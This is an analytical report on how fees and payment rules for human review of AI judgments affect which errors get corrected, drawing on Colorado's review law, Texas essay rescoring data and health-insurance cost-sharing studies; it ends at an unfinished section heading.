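# Who Pays for Human Checks on AI Judgments, and Which Errors Get Caught

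## How human checks on AI are paid for

AI systems now grade school essays, answer medical questions, value homes for property tax and help insurers decide which treatments to cover. They produce these results cheaply and in very large numbers, but having a person check one costs far more, so many go out unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this gap. In the model, the cost of producing an output keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and experience. The model concerns firms and whole economies, but the same gap affects an individual who doubts a single result. Somebody has to pay for the check, and the rule for who pays affects which people get one, and therefore which errors are found and who is left with the rest.

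Researchers have rarely studied paid checks on AI directly. The closest evidence often comes from courts and medicine, where people have paid for appeals and second opinions for much longer, but this evidence applies to AI only by analogy.

### Judgments, checks and errors

An AI judgment is a score, diagnosis, answer or decision that an AI system produces about a particular case. The subject is the person whose case it is, and the deployer is the company or public body that uses the system. A human check is a review of one AI judgment by a person who has the power to change it.

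Colorado has written something close to that last condition into law. In May 2026 it replaced its earlier AI statute with an act that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), people can request "meaningful human review" after an automated system contributes to a decision against them in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision, and information about the system's inputs and limitations. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

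Deployers owe the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so they could argue that a review costs too much. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists content moderation among the exclusions, so a social media user whose post an algorithm removes has no right to a human check under the act.

A wrong AI judgment is either a false positive, which finds something that is not there, such as fraud in an honest claim or a tumour in healthy tissue, or a false negative, which misses something that is there. Either kind can hurt or favour the subject, depending on what the system is looking for, and this affects which errors people ask to have checked. A lender's mistake gives an applicant reason to complain only if the lender refused the loan. The Colorado right arises only after an adverse outcome, so no review under it will start from a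 loan granted by mistake. A check can also introduce an error, called a wrong correction, by replacing a right judgment with a wrong one.

### Four roles

Every human check on an AI judgment involves four roles: paying for the check, deciding whether it happens, carrying it out, and suffering the consequences if an error stands. Sometimes, but not always, the person being judged holds every role except carrying out the check. For example, Doctronic, an American health service, lets patients consult its AI for free and sells a video visit with a doctor for $39. The patient decides whether to have the visit, pays for it, and stays ill if both the AI and the doctor are wrong.

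Elsewhere, different parties order the check, pay for it and suffer from the errors it misses. A second Colorado law of 2026, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026), forbids health insurers to refuse coverage on grounds of medical necessity solely on an AI system's output. A licensed clinician or another competent regulated professional must review the case first. The legislature requires this check, the insurer initially pays for it, and the patient suffers if it misses a wrong refusal. In Texas, a school district can request a rescoring of a student's essay and, under the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, owes $50 only if the score does not improve, but the student bears the consequences of the grade.

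A party that pays for checks but doesn't suffer from errors has a reason to keep the checks few and quick. Something similar can happen inside a single organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who may hand a task to an AI system and then chooses how much effort to spend checking the output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker is the one who makes it. In the paper's illustrative setting, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker can rationally stop checking sooner than would be best for the institution. Small differences in how well workers spot errors can also determine whether they check carefully or not at all. These results are theoretical, and the worker in the model is neither lazy nor misinformed.

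Payment takes five main forms. Who pays does not settle who starts the check, so the table gives both.

| Payment arrangement | Example | Who starts the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fee to the subject | Doctronic: AI chat free, doctor's visit $39 | The patient |
| Refundable fee | Texas essay rescoring: $50 unless the score rises | The school district |
| Free on request | Colorado's right to human review from 2027 (its summary mentions no fee) | The subject |
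| Paid by the deployer | Colorado insurers: professional review before an AI-based refusal of care | The law, in every such case |
| Paid by an insurer or the state | A doctor's visit after an AI chat, billed to health insurance | The patient |

The first and last rows describe the same visit, which Doctronic's *Quality Care in Seconds, Pricing That Makes Sense* lists as available either for cash or for the patient's usual copay. A copay is a form of cost-sharing, the part of an insured service's price that the patient pays, so even an insured check can carry a fee. The Colorado entry under "free on request" is provisional because the attorney general has authority to write rules on how people request a review.

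### When a check is worth buying

Where the subject decides, the choice comes down to a comparison. A check is worth buying if

p × d × L > λF + h

The left side is the subject's expected gain from a check. Here p is the subject's estimate of the chance that the judgment is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find and fix the error, and L is the loss the subject would then avoid. On the right, F is the fee and λ is the weight of money to the subject, set at 1 for someone of average means and higher for someone who would have to give up more to find the same sum. The hassle, h, is the time, effort and knowledge needed to get a check.

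Suppose a subject believes that one judgment in twenty is wrong, that a check fixes four errors in five, and that escaping an error would be worth $1,000. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $40. If the fee is $20 and the hassle amounts to $10, a person with λ = 1 faces a cost of $30 and buys the check. A person with λ = 2 counts the fee double, faces a cost of $50, and declines, although both have the same chance of an error and would suffer equally from it. If the judgment looks so odd that the subject puts the chance of error at one half, the check is worth $400, and only a person with λ above 19.5 would decline it.

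So p matters a great deal, and it is a belief. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell made litigants' knowledge of mistaken decisions his main argument for letting the affected party start a court appeal. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell 1995) argues that appeals draw on this knowledge and cost little because the higher court hears only some of the cases. *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (Shavell 1996) adds that a fee can help. It shows that if an appeal brings a higher return when an error has occurred than when it has not, some fee (or, where appeals are very costly, some subsidy) will fall between the two returns, and only the people with real errors will appeal. This works if people can tell whether an error has occurred. If everyone holds the same p, the fee can sort people only by money, hassle and the size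 of the stakes.

The value of d depends on the checker. Even conscientious reviewers lean towards an answer they have already seen. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers of court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. It found that when the AI recommendation was wrong, reviewers who saw it tended to rely on it too much, judging by a comparison with reviewers who worked without it. The differences were small, but they are still a reason to set d below 1.

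Hassle (h) is harder to quantify, and it can be decisive when F is zero. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) names cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as barriers to challenging algorithmic decisions in court. It also cites cases in which American states failed to notify people that a decision had been made about them, so those people could not even consider whether to challenge it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of objections, because people who know the procedure may still fear that using it will count against them. A low number of objections may therefore reflect either few errors or a large h.

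λ needs some care. It appears only on the cost side because L here covers losses such as a missed diagnosis or a repeated school year, which can hurt rich and poor alike. If the loss is itself money, say a tax bill that is $1,000 too high, the poorer person feels that more keenly as well. λ then multiplies both sides, and the poorer person has if anything the better reason to pay. If poorer people still buy fewer checks in such a case, the explanation has to lie elsewhere: they may not have the cash on the day, or they may have a smaller sum at stake.

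An appeal's value to the subject of an AI judgment can differ from its value to everyone. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, gives two reasons for this difference in courts. Appellants do not pay the court's costs or the other side's, so they may appeal too often. They also may not share in the wider benefits of a reversal, such as a clearer rule for later cases, which would lead them to appeal too seldom. The second reason probably matters more for AI, because one faulty scoring model can make the same mistake in thousands of cases, while the subject who pays to expose it considers only the benefit in their own case.

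Checks may also be worth doing in stages. In one of Shavell's examples, a full appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so a case with a 25% chance of reversal is not worth a full appeal because the expected benefit is only $62,500. But suppose a preliminary look costing $20,000 can separate strong cases, with a 90% chance of reversal, from weak ones, with a 10% chance. About 19% of these cases will turn out to be strong, and each strong case is worth $125,000 after the cost of the appeal. That averages roughly $23,400 for every case looked at, just enough to cover the $20,000 preliminary look. A quick human look could similarly identify which AI judgments are worth re-examining in full.

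### Ten thousand judgments

An invented example shows how individual choices add up. An AI makes 10,000 judgments, half about better-off subjects and half about poorer ones, and 5% are wrong in each group. A check fixes 80% of the wrong answers it covers and spoils 2% of the right ones. 30% of the better-off subjects and 5% of the poorer ones buy a check. Neither group can tell which answers are wrong, so the checked cases have the same 5% error rate as the rest. The gap in uptake between the groups is deliberately wide.

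The better-off subjects buy 1,500 checks, which cover 75 errors and correct 60 of them. The poorer subjects buy 250 checks, which cover 12.5 errors on average and correct 10.

| | Better-off | Poorer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors before any check | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Checks bought | 1,500 | 250 | 1,750 |
| Errors fixed | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Errors left | 190 | 240 | 430 |
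| Errors left if the same checks are spread evenly | 215 | 215 | 430 |

The table covers only the original errors, not the correct answers that checks make wrong. Splitting the 1,750 checks evenly would give each group 875 and fix 35 errors in each, for the same total of 70 as selling them. Compared with an even split, selling the checks moves 25 unfixed errors from the better-off group to the poorer one.

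That equality depends on both groups starting with the same error rate. Suppose there are still 500 errors in total, but the system gets 3% of the better-off subjects' cases wrong and 7% of the poorer subjects'. The purchased checks then fix 36 errors in the better-off group and 14 in the poorer one, 50 in all, while an even spread would fix 70. In this case, selling checks leaves more errors uncorrected as well as distributing them differently. But selling checks could fix more errors than an even spread if the people who buy them are good at sensing when something is wrong.

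Property tax records from Cook County, Illinois, are one large source of real data on who challenges an algorithm's judgments. A machine-learning model values homes there, and owners can appeal. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) reports that from 2021 to 2024 owners appealed about 13% of valuations to the assessor, and about half of those who appealed got a lower value. The owner of a home assessed at 2.7 times the value of another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to succeed. At a given assessed value, owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less and hired professional help less often. When they did appeal, they won somewhat larger reductions. Liu reads this as consistent with owners appealing when the over-assessment is easy to notice, or in the terms used here, when p is high. The pattern is descriptive,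 because the records do not show how many of the owners who did not appeal were over-assessed.

Cook County also resembles the unequal version of the example. The new model removed about half of Chicago's tendency to over-assess cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The remaining half affected the owners least likely to appeal. Yet appeals did little to widen the gap. Liu found that the model's improvement was almost exactly the same whether measured before or after appeals, because the reductions owners won averaged only 1.2% across all homes sold.

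## What patient charges show about demand for checks

A fee for a human check saves reviewers' time by deterring some people from asking for one. Little is lost if those people had little to gain from a check, but errors go uncorrected if their cases are as likely as anyone's to contain them. Health economists have spent half a century studying which patients forgo care when they are charged for it, and this section draws on their work.

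Insurers make patients pay part of the cost of their care largely because of moral hazard, the tendency to use more of a service when insurance makes it cheap. A patient who pays nothing may accept a $100 scan worth only $10 to them, and everyone who pays premiums covers the cost. Cost-sharing should discourage such scans. If patients know roughly what each service is worth to them, they should give up the least valuable care first and keep the most valuable.

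### The RAND experiment

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested this in the United States between 1971 and 1982. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises the design and results. RAND recruited 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 members under 65, and randomly assigned them to different insurance plans for three to five years. One plan made care free. Others charged families 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill, up to a yearly ceiling of $1,000 or a set share of income, whichever was lower. Because families were assigned at random, differences in use between the plans reflect the charges and not the kind of people who choose a particular plan.

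Families who paid 25% of their bills spent 20% less on care than families with free care, and those who paid 95% spent about 30% less. A 25% charge therefore produced about two-thirds of the reduction seen at 95%. Families spent less because they used fewer services, not because they found cheaper ones, and most of the reduction came from people who never started care. Once a patient had seen a doctor, the charge had only a modest effect on the care that followed.

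RAND's analysts grouped medical conditions by how well outpatient treatment works for them, to find out which care people gave up. The table shows the percentage of participants who had at least one episode of care in a year, and the relative fall calculated from these rounded percentages.

| How well care works | Adults: free → charged | Fall | Children: free → charged | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
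| Highly effective, acute conditions | 28 → 19 | 32% | 32 → 23 | 28% |
| Highly effective, acute or chronic | 17 → 13 | 24% | 19 → 16 | 16% |
| Highly effective, chronic conditions | 13 → 11 | 15% | 4 → 2 | 50% |
| Quite effective | 23 → 18 | 22% | 22 → 18 | 18% |
| Less effective | 30 → 19 | 37% | 13 → 10 | 23% |
| Rarely effective | 11 → 7 | 36% | 5 → 3 | 40% |
| Rarely effective, self-care as good as a doctor | 39 → 29 | 26% | 36 → 24 | 33% |

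Brook and colleagues conclude that charges reduced effective and less effective care in roughly equal proportions. Among adults, less effective care fell somewhat more, but they also gave up nearly a third of their care for acute conditions that doctors treat very well. The children's figures show no clear pattern. Hospital records support the same conclusion, since 23% of admissions were inappropriate both among patients who paid and among those who did not. A charge that discouraged mainly needless stays would have lowered the share among those who paid.

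The best argument for charges comes from the same experiment, in which most participants who used less care ended up no less healthy. Even an indiscriminate cut in care does little harm if much of that care has little benefit. The exceptions were among the poorest and sickest 6% of the sample, who did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions RAND measured. Poorer patients with high blood pressure controlled it better when care was free, and the researchers projected that this would lower deaths among people with the condition by about 10%.

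RAND also gave some families free care through a cooperative that managed its members' treatment. These families had 39% fewer hospital admissions than families with free care elsewhere, and their health was no different. Charging patients is therefore only one way to limit use, and the cooperative did at least as well by deciding for its members.

However, the RAND categories rank conditions rather than individual patients. Within each category, the people who stayed home may have been those with the mildest cases, and the table would not show this.

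### Screening, deductibles and drugs

Women usually can't rely on symptoms to decide whether a mammogram is worth paying for, because an early breast tumour usually causes none. Trivedi, Rakowski and Ayanian (2008) studied what happened when some private plans within Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began to charge for mammograms. Their data covered 174 plans and 366,475 women aged 65 to 69 between 2001 and 2004, according to The Hospitalist. The charges were small, ranging from $12.50 to $35 and averaging $20 (Brown University, 2008).

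In plans with full coverage, 77.5% of women had a mammogram every two years, compared with 69.2% in plans that charged. If the charge caused the whole difference, it kept away about one in nine of the women who would otherwise have gone. Part of the gap could have another cause, because poorer and less educated women were more likely to be in the plans that charged. But Trivedi and colleagues also compared seven plans that introduced a charge with 14 that did not. MDedge's *Cost Sharing May Lower Mammography Rates* reports that screening fell by 5% in the plans that began charging and rose by 3% in the others. The charge had a larger effect on women in less affluent and less educated areas, according to The Hospitalist, as one would expect if the same $20 is harder for them to spare.

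*What Does a Deductible Do?* (Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues, 2017) helps show whether charges go wrong only when people are short of money or education, because it studied people with plenty of both. A large American firm with at least 35,000 employees, whose median income was between $125,000 and $150,000, moved them from free health care to a plan with a deductible, an amount that patients must pay in full each year before the insurance contributes. The firm gave employees an online tool for comparing prices and paid each of them a lump sum close to the average amount that patients would now have to pay. Since every employee had to switch, the researchers compared spending before and after the change. They got similar results when they used outside groups as controls.

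Spending fell by 11.8% to 13.8%. As in the RAND experiment, people saved by using less care rather than by finding lower prices. They had 26% fewer CT scans for acute sinus infections and 31% fewer head scans for ordinary headaches, both of which clinical guidelines class as low-value. They also bought 48% less diabetes medicine, 24% less blood pressure medicine and 20% less cholesterol medicine.

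Use of preventive services fell by 7.5% in the first year after the switch, even though they were free both before and after it. Employees went to the doctor less often because other parts of a visit now cost money, so they missed the free services they would have received there. Among those who did go, the number of preventive services per visit rose slightly.

The employees also misread the price. Someone with a serious illness was almost certain to use up the deductible during the year and would often reach the plan's ceiling on what a patient can pay. For a patient who is bound to reach that ceiling, a scan in January adds nothing to what they pay over the year, so its real price is close to zero. The sickest quarter of employees still cut back while they were below the deductible. Across the whole workforce, employees below the deductible spent 42% less than comparable people had under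 free care, even after the researchers adjusted for what the care would really cost them by the end of the year. They did no better in the second year. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest short-sightedness, poor information and a lack of ready cash as possible reasons.

The RAND categories left open whether the patients with least need are the ones who stay away. Answering that requires data on each person's risk, which Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024) have for medicines in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*. They used a quirk in Medicare's drug insurance. In the years they studied, a typical plan paid about three-quarters of drug costs until the total for the calendar year reached roughly $2,500, after which the patient paid everything until a much higher limit. People who joined partway through their first year received the whole allowance regardless of how many months remained. In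 2008, someone who joined in February could therefore use $228 worth of drugs a month before the price jumped, while someone who joined in September could use $628 worth. Most people join in the month they turn 65, so the size of their monthly drug budget was in effect random.

The sample contained 358,706 people. Among those whose early spending put them on course to reach the limit, a budget $100 a month smaller raised the death rate in December by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9%. This is about 16 more deaths per 100,000 people that month, on a base of roughly 118. To test whether chance could explain this, Chandra and colleagues repeated the calculation 541 times in groups whose budgets did not depend on when they joined, and found a larger effect in only 14. Their 2021 draft had expressed the result as a 32.7% rise in deaths when the price went up by $10.40 per drug. The later version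 does not tie the deaths to any one price, because joining early changes prices and purchases in several months at once.

The patients who most needed their medicine cut back most. For each $100 cut from the monthly budget, people at high predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke went without their heart drugs for 2.46 days, compared with 0.60 days for people at lower risk. This happened in both richer and poorer areas. In a survey of Medicare-age patients on medication, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

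We can't infer much about human checks from the death rate itself, because some of these drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and skipping a check carries no such extra risk. The relevant finding is who stopped, and people chose worse than they would have at random.

### When people misjudge what they are giving up

Moral hazard alone cannot explain these results. In 2015 the economists Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein proposed the term behavioral hazard for mistakes about what care is worth. A patient may stop taking a blood pressure pill because it costs $10 and its benefit is invisible. *Economic Evidence on Cost Sharing and Alternative Insurance Designs*, a systematic review, found that studies generally treat the two hazards as opposites, with moral hazard leading to too much care and behavioral hazard to too little of the most beneficial care. In principle, behavioral hazard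 can also lead to too much care, as when someone is sure that an antibiotic will cure a cold.

An invented example shows how much depends on which hazard is at work. In it, a human check costs $30 to carry out, and 100 people could have one. The check is worth $10 to each of 80 people, because their cases are simple, and $200 to each of the other 20. If checks are free and no trouble to get, all 100 take one. The other rows assume a $30 fee and differ only in who pays it.

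| Who gets a check | Checks | Cost of checks | Value of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because it is free | 100 | $3,000 | $4,800 | $1,800 |
| Only the 20 with most to gain | 20 | $600 | $4,000 | $3,400 |
| Half of each group | 50 | $1,500 | $2,400 | $900 |
| 45 with little to gain, 5 with much | 50 | $1,500 | $1,450 | −$50 |

When people know what a check is worth to them, the fee nearly doubles the net gain, which is the moral hazard argument for charging. When they cannot tell, the fee halves both the number of checks and the net gain. When the people with the most at stake are the quickest to drop out, as in the drug study, the remaining checks are worth less than they cost.

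A fee that deters people regardless of their need for a check can still save money, but only if the average check is worth less than it costs. In that case, offering no checks would be better still. This may be why the RAND experiment found little average harm from an indiscriminate cut in care, since much of the care people gave up probably did little for them. So a fee is justified only if people can judge their own need or most checks are a waste.

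Behavioral hazard also suggests a different remedy: lowering the price for those who have most to gain. RAND researchers later estimated that reducing charges for the patients who most needed cholesterol-lowering drugs could save more than $1 billion a year, because more of them would take the drugs and stay out of hospital. But someone has to identify these patients, which a doctor can do for cholesterol by looking at the medical record.

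### A free result and a charge for the follow-up

The closest medical parallel to a human check on an AI judgment is the follow-up to an abnormal screening result. Screening gives very large numbers of people a quick result, and some of them then need a specialist to take a closer look. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made most screening mammograms free in the US, but not the further images or procedures that some patients need afterward. *Out-of-Pocket Costs of Diagnostic Breast Imaging Services After Screening Mammography* (Lowry, Bell and colleagues, 2021) notes that these follow more than 10% of screenings. A woman could therefore get an alarming result for free and then have to pay to find out whether it was right. Doctronic similarly offers its AI chat for free and charges $39 for a doctor's visit.

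The parallel with human checks on AI judgments is imperfect. Patients have a follow-up after a positive result but almost never after a negative one, so follow-ups don't catch the cancers that a screening misses. Also, an AI's wrong score or refusal stays in effect if nobody checks it, whereas a woman who skips the follow-up to an abnormal mammogram gets neither reassurance nor treatment.

*Patient Cost-Sharing and Utilization of Breast Cancer Diagnostic Imaging* (Hughes, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) examined the insurance claims of 230,845 American women who had a screening mammogram in 2016. About 11% had further imaging, for which they paid $75 on average. The researchers inferred from the claims how each plan charged its members. Women in plans that relied mainly on fixed copays had 24 fewer follow-up images per 1,000 patients than women in the plans with the lowest overall costs, and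 women in plans that relied on deductibles had 16 fewer.

These differences are modest and do not rise steadily with price, since the deductible plans cost patients more overall than the copay plans did. Claims record which images women had, not which ones a doctor recommended. Hughes and colleagues found no significant difference in biopsies, the tissue samples used to determine whether a growth is cancer. Perhaps women with the most worrying results had biopsies whatever the price, which would be a sign of sorting. But biopsies were rare in every plan, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

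Other research suggests that charges delay follow-up as well as preventing some of it. *Redefining Cancer Screening Coverage* (Taylor, Fendrick and Dossett, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which women who moved to high-deductible plans waited longer for diagnostic imaging, biopsy and chemotherapy than women who stayed on low-deductible plans. The paper adds that no study has yet compared how long patients survive under different levels of charges.

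The federal rule has since changed. In December 2024 the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) accepted a guideline that counts further imaging and lab tests on tissue as part of breast screening when the first mammogram makes them necessary. Most private health plans must therefore cover them without cost-sharing in plan years starting from late December 2025, which for most plans means from 2026. The guideline applies to women at average risk of breast cancer. Older plans that the 2010 law exempts from some of its requirements, known as "grandfathered" plans, do not have to follow it. HRSA's *Update to the Women's Preventive Services Guidelines* (2026) extends this coverage to follow-up tests for cervical cancer, from 2027 for most plans.

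Some patients may still receive a bill. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2026) warns that insurers interpret the requirements differently, which can limit access to timely follow-up.

### What removing a charge achieves

Abolishing a charge usually brings back some of the people it kept away, but many others still do not come. When the Affordable Care Act ended charges for screening mammograms, screening rose by nearly six percentage points in the Medicare plans that had been charging and did not change in plans that had always offered full coverage, according to AuntMinnie's *More women get breast screening after ACA bans copays*. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier found a slightly larger gap of 8.3 points, with about 31% of women going unscreened in plans that charged, compared with 22.5% of women who would have paid nothing. By that comparison, price explains roughly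 a quarter of the missed mammograms in the plans that charged.

The effect may be even smaller for follow-up colonoscopy. People can screen themselves for bowel cancer with a stool test at home, but a doctor needs to examine the bowel if the result is positive. *Comparison of Screening Colonoscopy Rates After Positive Noninvasive Testing for Colorectal Cancer* compared Oregon and Kentucky, which had ended charges for the follow-up, with neighbouring states that had not. Overall screening rose in Oregon but not in Kentucky. Neither state had a significant increase in colonoscopies among people who had started with a noninvasive test. The researchers could not see the test results, so their figures include many people who did not need a colonoscopy, which could hide a real increase among those who did.

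The result still casts some doubt on certain optimistic forecasts. Taylor and colleagues cite a model in which free follow-up colonoscopies reduce deaths from bowel cancer by 13%. It assumes that colonoscopy rates would rise by ten percentage points once the charge was removed.

Many patients with a positive stool test never have the follow-up colonoscopy. Fendrick, Kisiel and colleagues (2023), some of whom work for a company that makes a stool test, report in *A Call to Action to Increase Uptake of Follow-Up Colonoscopy* that only 56% had one within a year. *Rates and Timing of Follow-up Colonoscopy After a Positive Stool-Based Test* put the figure at 68.5% in one American health system, where the median wait was 109 days. *Health Policy and Screening for Colorectal Cancer in the United States* reviews the reasons. At 12 hospitals and clinics for military veterans, 38% of patients with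 a positive test had no colonoscopy. About a third of these had declined it, 12% had trouble with scheduling and 3% with transport. In a Texas health system for people with little or no insurance, 38% of those who missed the follow-up had problems with insurance and 29% faced social barriers. Price matters to some of these patients, but for many the main obstacle is the hassle or the procedure itself.

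Helping patients with practical obstacles can raise screening rates. HRSA's 2024 notice reports a pooled analysis of 33 randomised trials of "patient navigation", with 35,752 patients. In patient navigation, a person contacts patients, finds out what is stopping them from being screened, and helps arrange things such as transport or translation. Breast screening rates were 14.1% higher among patients who had this help. Since 2026 most plans have also had to cover patient navigation without charge.

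### From patients to users of AI

Patients deciding on a follow-up usually have a doctor's advice, such as a radiologist's finding or a clinic's letter saying that the result needs attention, yet a large share still do not go. A person unsure about an AI judgment often has no comparable adviser, and the only expert opinion available may be the AI output in question. RAND found that charges mainly affected the decision to start care, before a doctor was involved, and a person deciding whether to pay for a human check is at the same point. A fee therefore seems likely to deter AI users at least as readily as it deters patients, and to be no better at picking out the cases with errors.

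There will be exceptions where people can judge the result for themselves. A student may know that an essay deserved more than the lowest score, and a homeowner can look up what the house next door is worth. But noticing an error may not be enough if people cannot also judge how much it matters. Patients in the RAND experiment could often feel their symptoms, and that did not make them much better at choosing which care to give up.

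We should not assume that fees for checking AI judgments would have effects of the same size as medical charges. A $20 charge that lowers mammography rates by eight percentage points is weak evidence of how a $20 fee would affect requests to review a refused loan, because the applicant already knows the result is bad and may have thousands of dollars at stake. More checking is also not always better, since medical follow-ups can find cancers that would never have caused harm.

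Moral hazard could also be a bigger problem for AI checks than for medical ones. Colonoscopies are uncomfortable, so few people want one they do not need, even when it is free. Asking for a human to regrade an essay is quick and painless, and if a regrade can only raise the score, every disappointed student has a reason to ask. A fee might make sense there, perhaps a refundable one like the Texas rescoring fee. Even a refundable fee calls for caution, though, because employees in the deductible study responded to the immediate price even when they would not really end up paying it.

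## What a refundable fee does: essay scoring in Texas

Texas charges $50 to rescore an essay unless the score rises. The fee should discourage people who are merely disappointed, but not those with good reason to think their score is wrong. Texas has combined this fee with computer scoring since December 2023, so it is one of the few sources of figures on paid human checks of AI judgments.

### How the state scores an essay

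Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from third grade into high school. Since the 2022–23 school year, state law has capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of the points, so students now write many more answers. They wrote about 15.8 million on the 2024 tests, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Districts must receive the results within 21 days. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that scoring every written answer by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million.

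According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine first scores every answer on the English-language tests. The agency trains the engine separately for each question on answers that people have already scored, and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The engine also gives each score a confidence value, which estimates how likely a human scorer would be to give the same score.

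At least a quarter of the answers then go to a person. Some have low confidence values, often because they lie on the border between two scores. The engine cannot handle others, such as very short or off-topic essays. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that a random sample also goes to human scorers as a check on the engine. If a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's.

This report counts the engine's scores as AI judgments because the engine learns patterns from examples and gives each student a score. The agency, however, told The Austin Chronicle that the engine is not AI in the way ChatGPT is, because it only looks for patterns in large samples of writing.

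Most answers therefore get no human reading unless someone requests one. A parent can raise a concern, but only district staff can file the request. They must include a purchase order number, according to the Texas Assessment Program. Any bill goes to the district, so a family pays the $50 only if the district passes it on. A person rescores the answer, and the score can rise or stay the same but not fall.

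### Requests and results

Few districts used this route at first. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the number of requests on the reading tests for three successive springs. The 2025 results in the table come from *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) and date from late July, when the agency was still processing requests.

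| Spring | Rescoring requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

Requests covered only about 2% of the 3.2 million reading tests that students took in spring 2026, up from 0.7% of slightly more than 3 million in 2025.

Dallas resubmitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with a higher score. The oddest results were in third grade, where scores rose on about 70% of the tests that districts resubmitted statewide. Dallas resubmitted roughly 450 third-grade tests, and scores rose on 85% of them, in nearly 40% of cases by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde asked what had happened in third grade, and the agency does not seem to have answered publicly.

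The success rate fell as requests increased. Districts sent about 43,000 more tests in 2026 than in 2025 and got roughly 7,000 more raised scores, equivalent to a 17% success rate on the added requests. This is consistent with districts having sent their strongest cases first. The comparison is rough, because the students and questions were different and the state had begun rescoring some essays automatically by 2026.

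The fee was $50 throughout, so it can't explain why requests were so rare in 2024 or why they then grew. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had been talking to one another and reading about the process in the press. They were learning that a rescore was available and often worked.

### The arithmetic of a refundable fee

Because the fee is refunded if a rescore raises the score, a request costs F(1 − p) on average, where F is the fee and p is the chance of a raised score. This p combines two chances that the earlier formula for buying a check treated separately, the chance that the judgment is wrong and the chance that a check would fix it. At the 2025 rate of 28%, a request costs an average of $50 × 0.72, or $36. It takes an average of 1/p requests to get one raised score, so each raised score costs F(1 − p)/p, or about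 $129.

The same calculation for other groups of tests shows how much the price depends on the strength of the case. One group comes from Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students that sent in a sample of 79 tests.

| Tests sent for rescoring | Share raised | Expected cost per request | Cost per raised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, third grade, 2025 | 85% | $7.50 | $9 |
| Texas, third grade, 2025 | 70% | $15.00 | $21 |
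| Alpine, 2025 | 37% | $31.50 | $85 |
| Dallas, all tests sent, 2025 | 35% | $32.50 | $93 |
| Texas, all tests sent, 2025 | 28% | $36.00 | $129 |
| Texas, all tests sent, 2026 | 21% | $39.50 | $188 |

A flat, non-refundable fee of $36 would have brought in about as much money in 2025. But the fee would have been the same for a third-grade essay whose score was very likely to go up as for one with hardly any chance. With the refund, a strong request costs little on average, while a weak one costs close to the full $50.

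It also helps people who are short of money, though only up to a point. With L for the value of a higher score, λ for the weight of money to the person asking and h for the hassle, a request is worth making if

p × L > λF(1 − p) + h

Ignoring the hassle, p has to be greater than λF/(λF + L) with the refund, or λF/L under a flat fee of the same size. Suppose a higher score is worth $200 to a student. A family of average means (λ = 1) should ask for a rescore if the chance of success is at least 20% with the refund, or 25% without it. A family for whom money matters three times as much (λ = 3) needs a 43% chance with the refund, or 75% without it. The refund narrows the gap between the two families from 50 percentage points to 23, but at the 2025 success rate of 28%, the first family would still ask and the second would not.

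The fee also discourages requests when little is at stake. If a higher score is worth only $10, even the family of average means needs an 83% chance of success for a request to be worthwhile, so a score that is probably wrong can stand.

If people can't judge their own chances and all expect the same 28%, the refundable fee has the same effect as a flat $36 charge.

Without any fee, a district could send in every test at no risk. Kelly Kovacs, chief academic officer of a district near San Antonio, guessed that the fee exists to prevent this, according to the San Antonio Report. Agency officials replied that they had charged $50 for years and that the fee had nothing to do with the engine.

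Still, the $50 fee is high compared with the cost of ordinary scoring. The engine scores about 12 million answers a year without a human scorer. The agency estimates that having people score those answers too would cost $15 million to $20 million, or less than $2 an answer. A single request costs more to handle than an answer in a large batch and may cover more than one answer, but the fee probably still does more to limit requests than to recover costs.

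### Why a district takes the bet and a family may not

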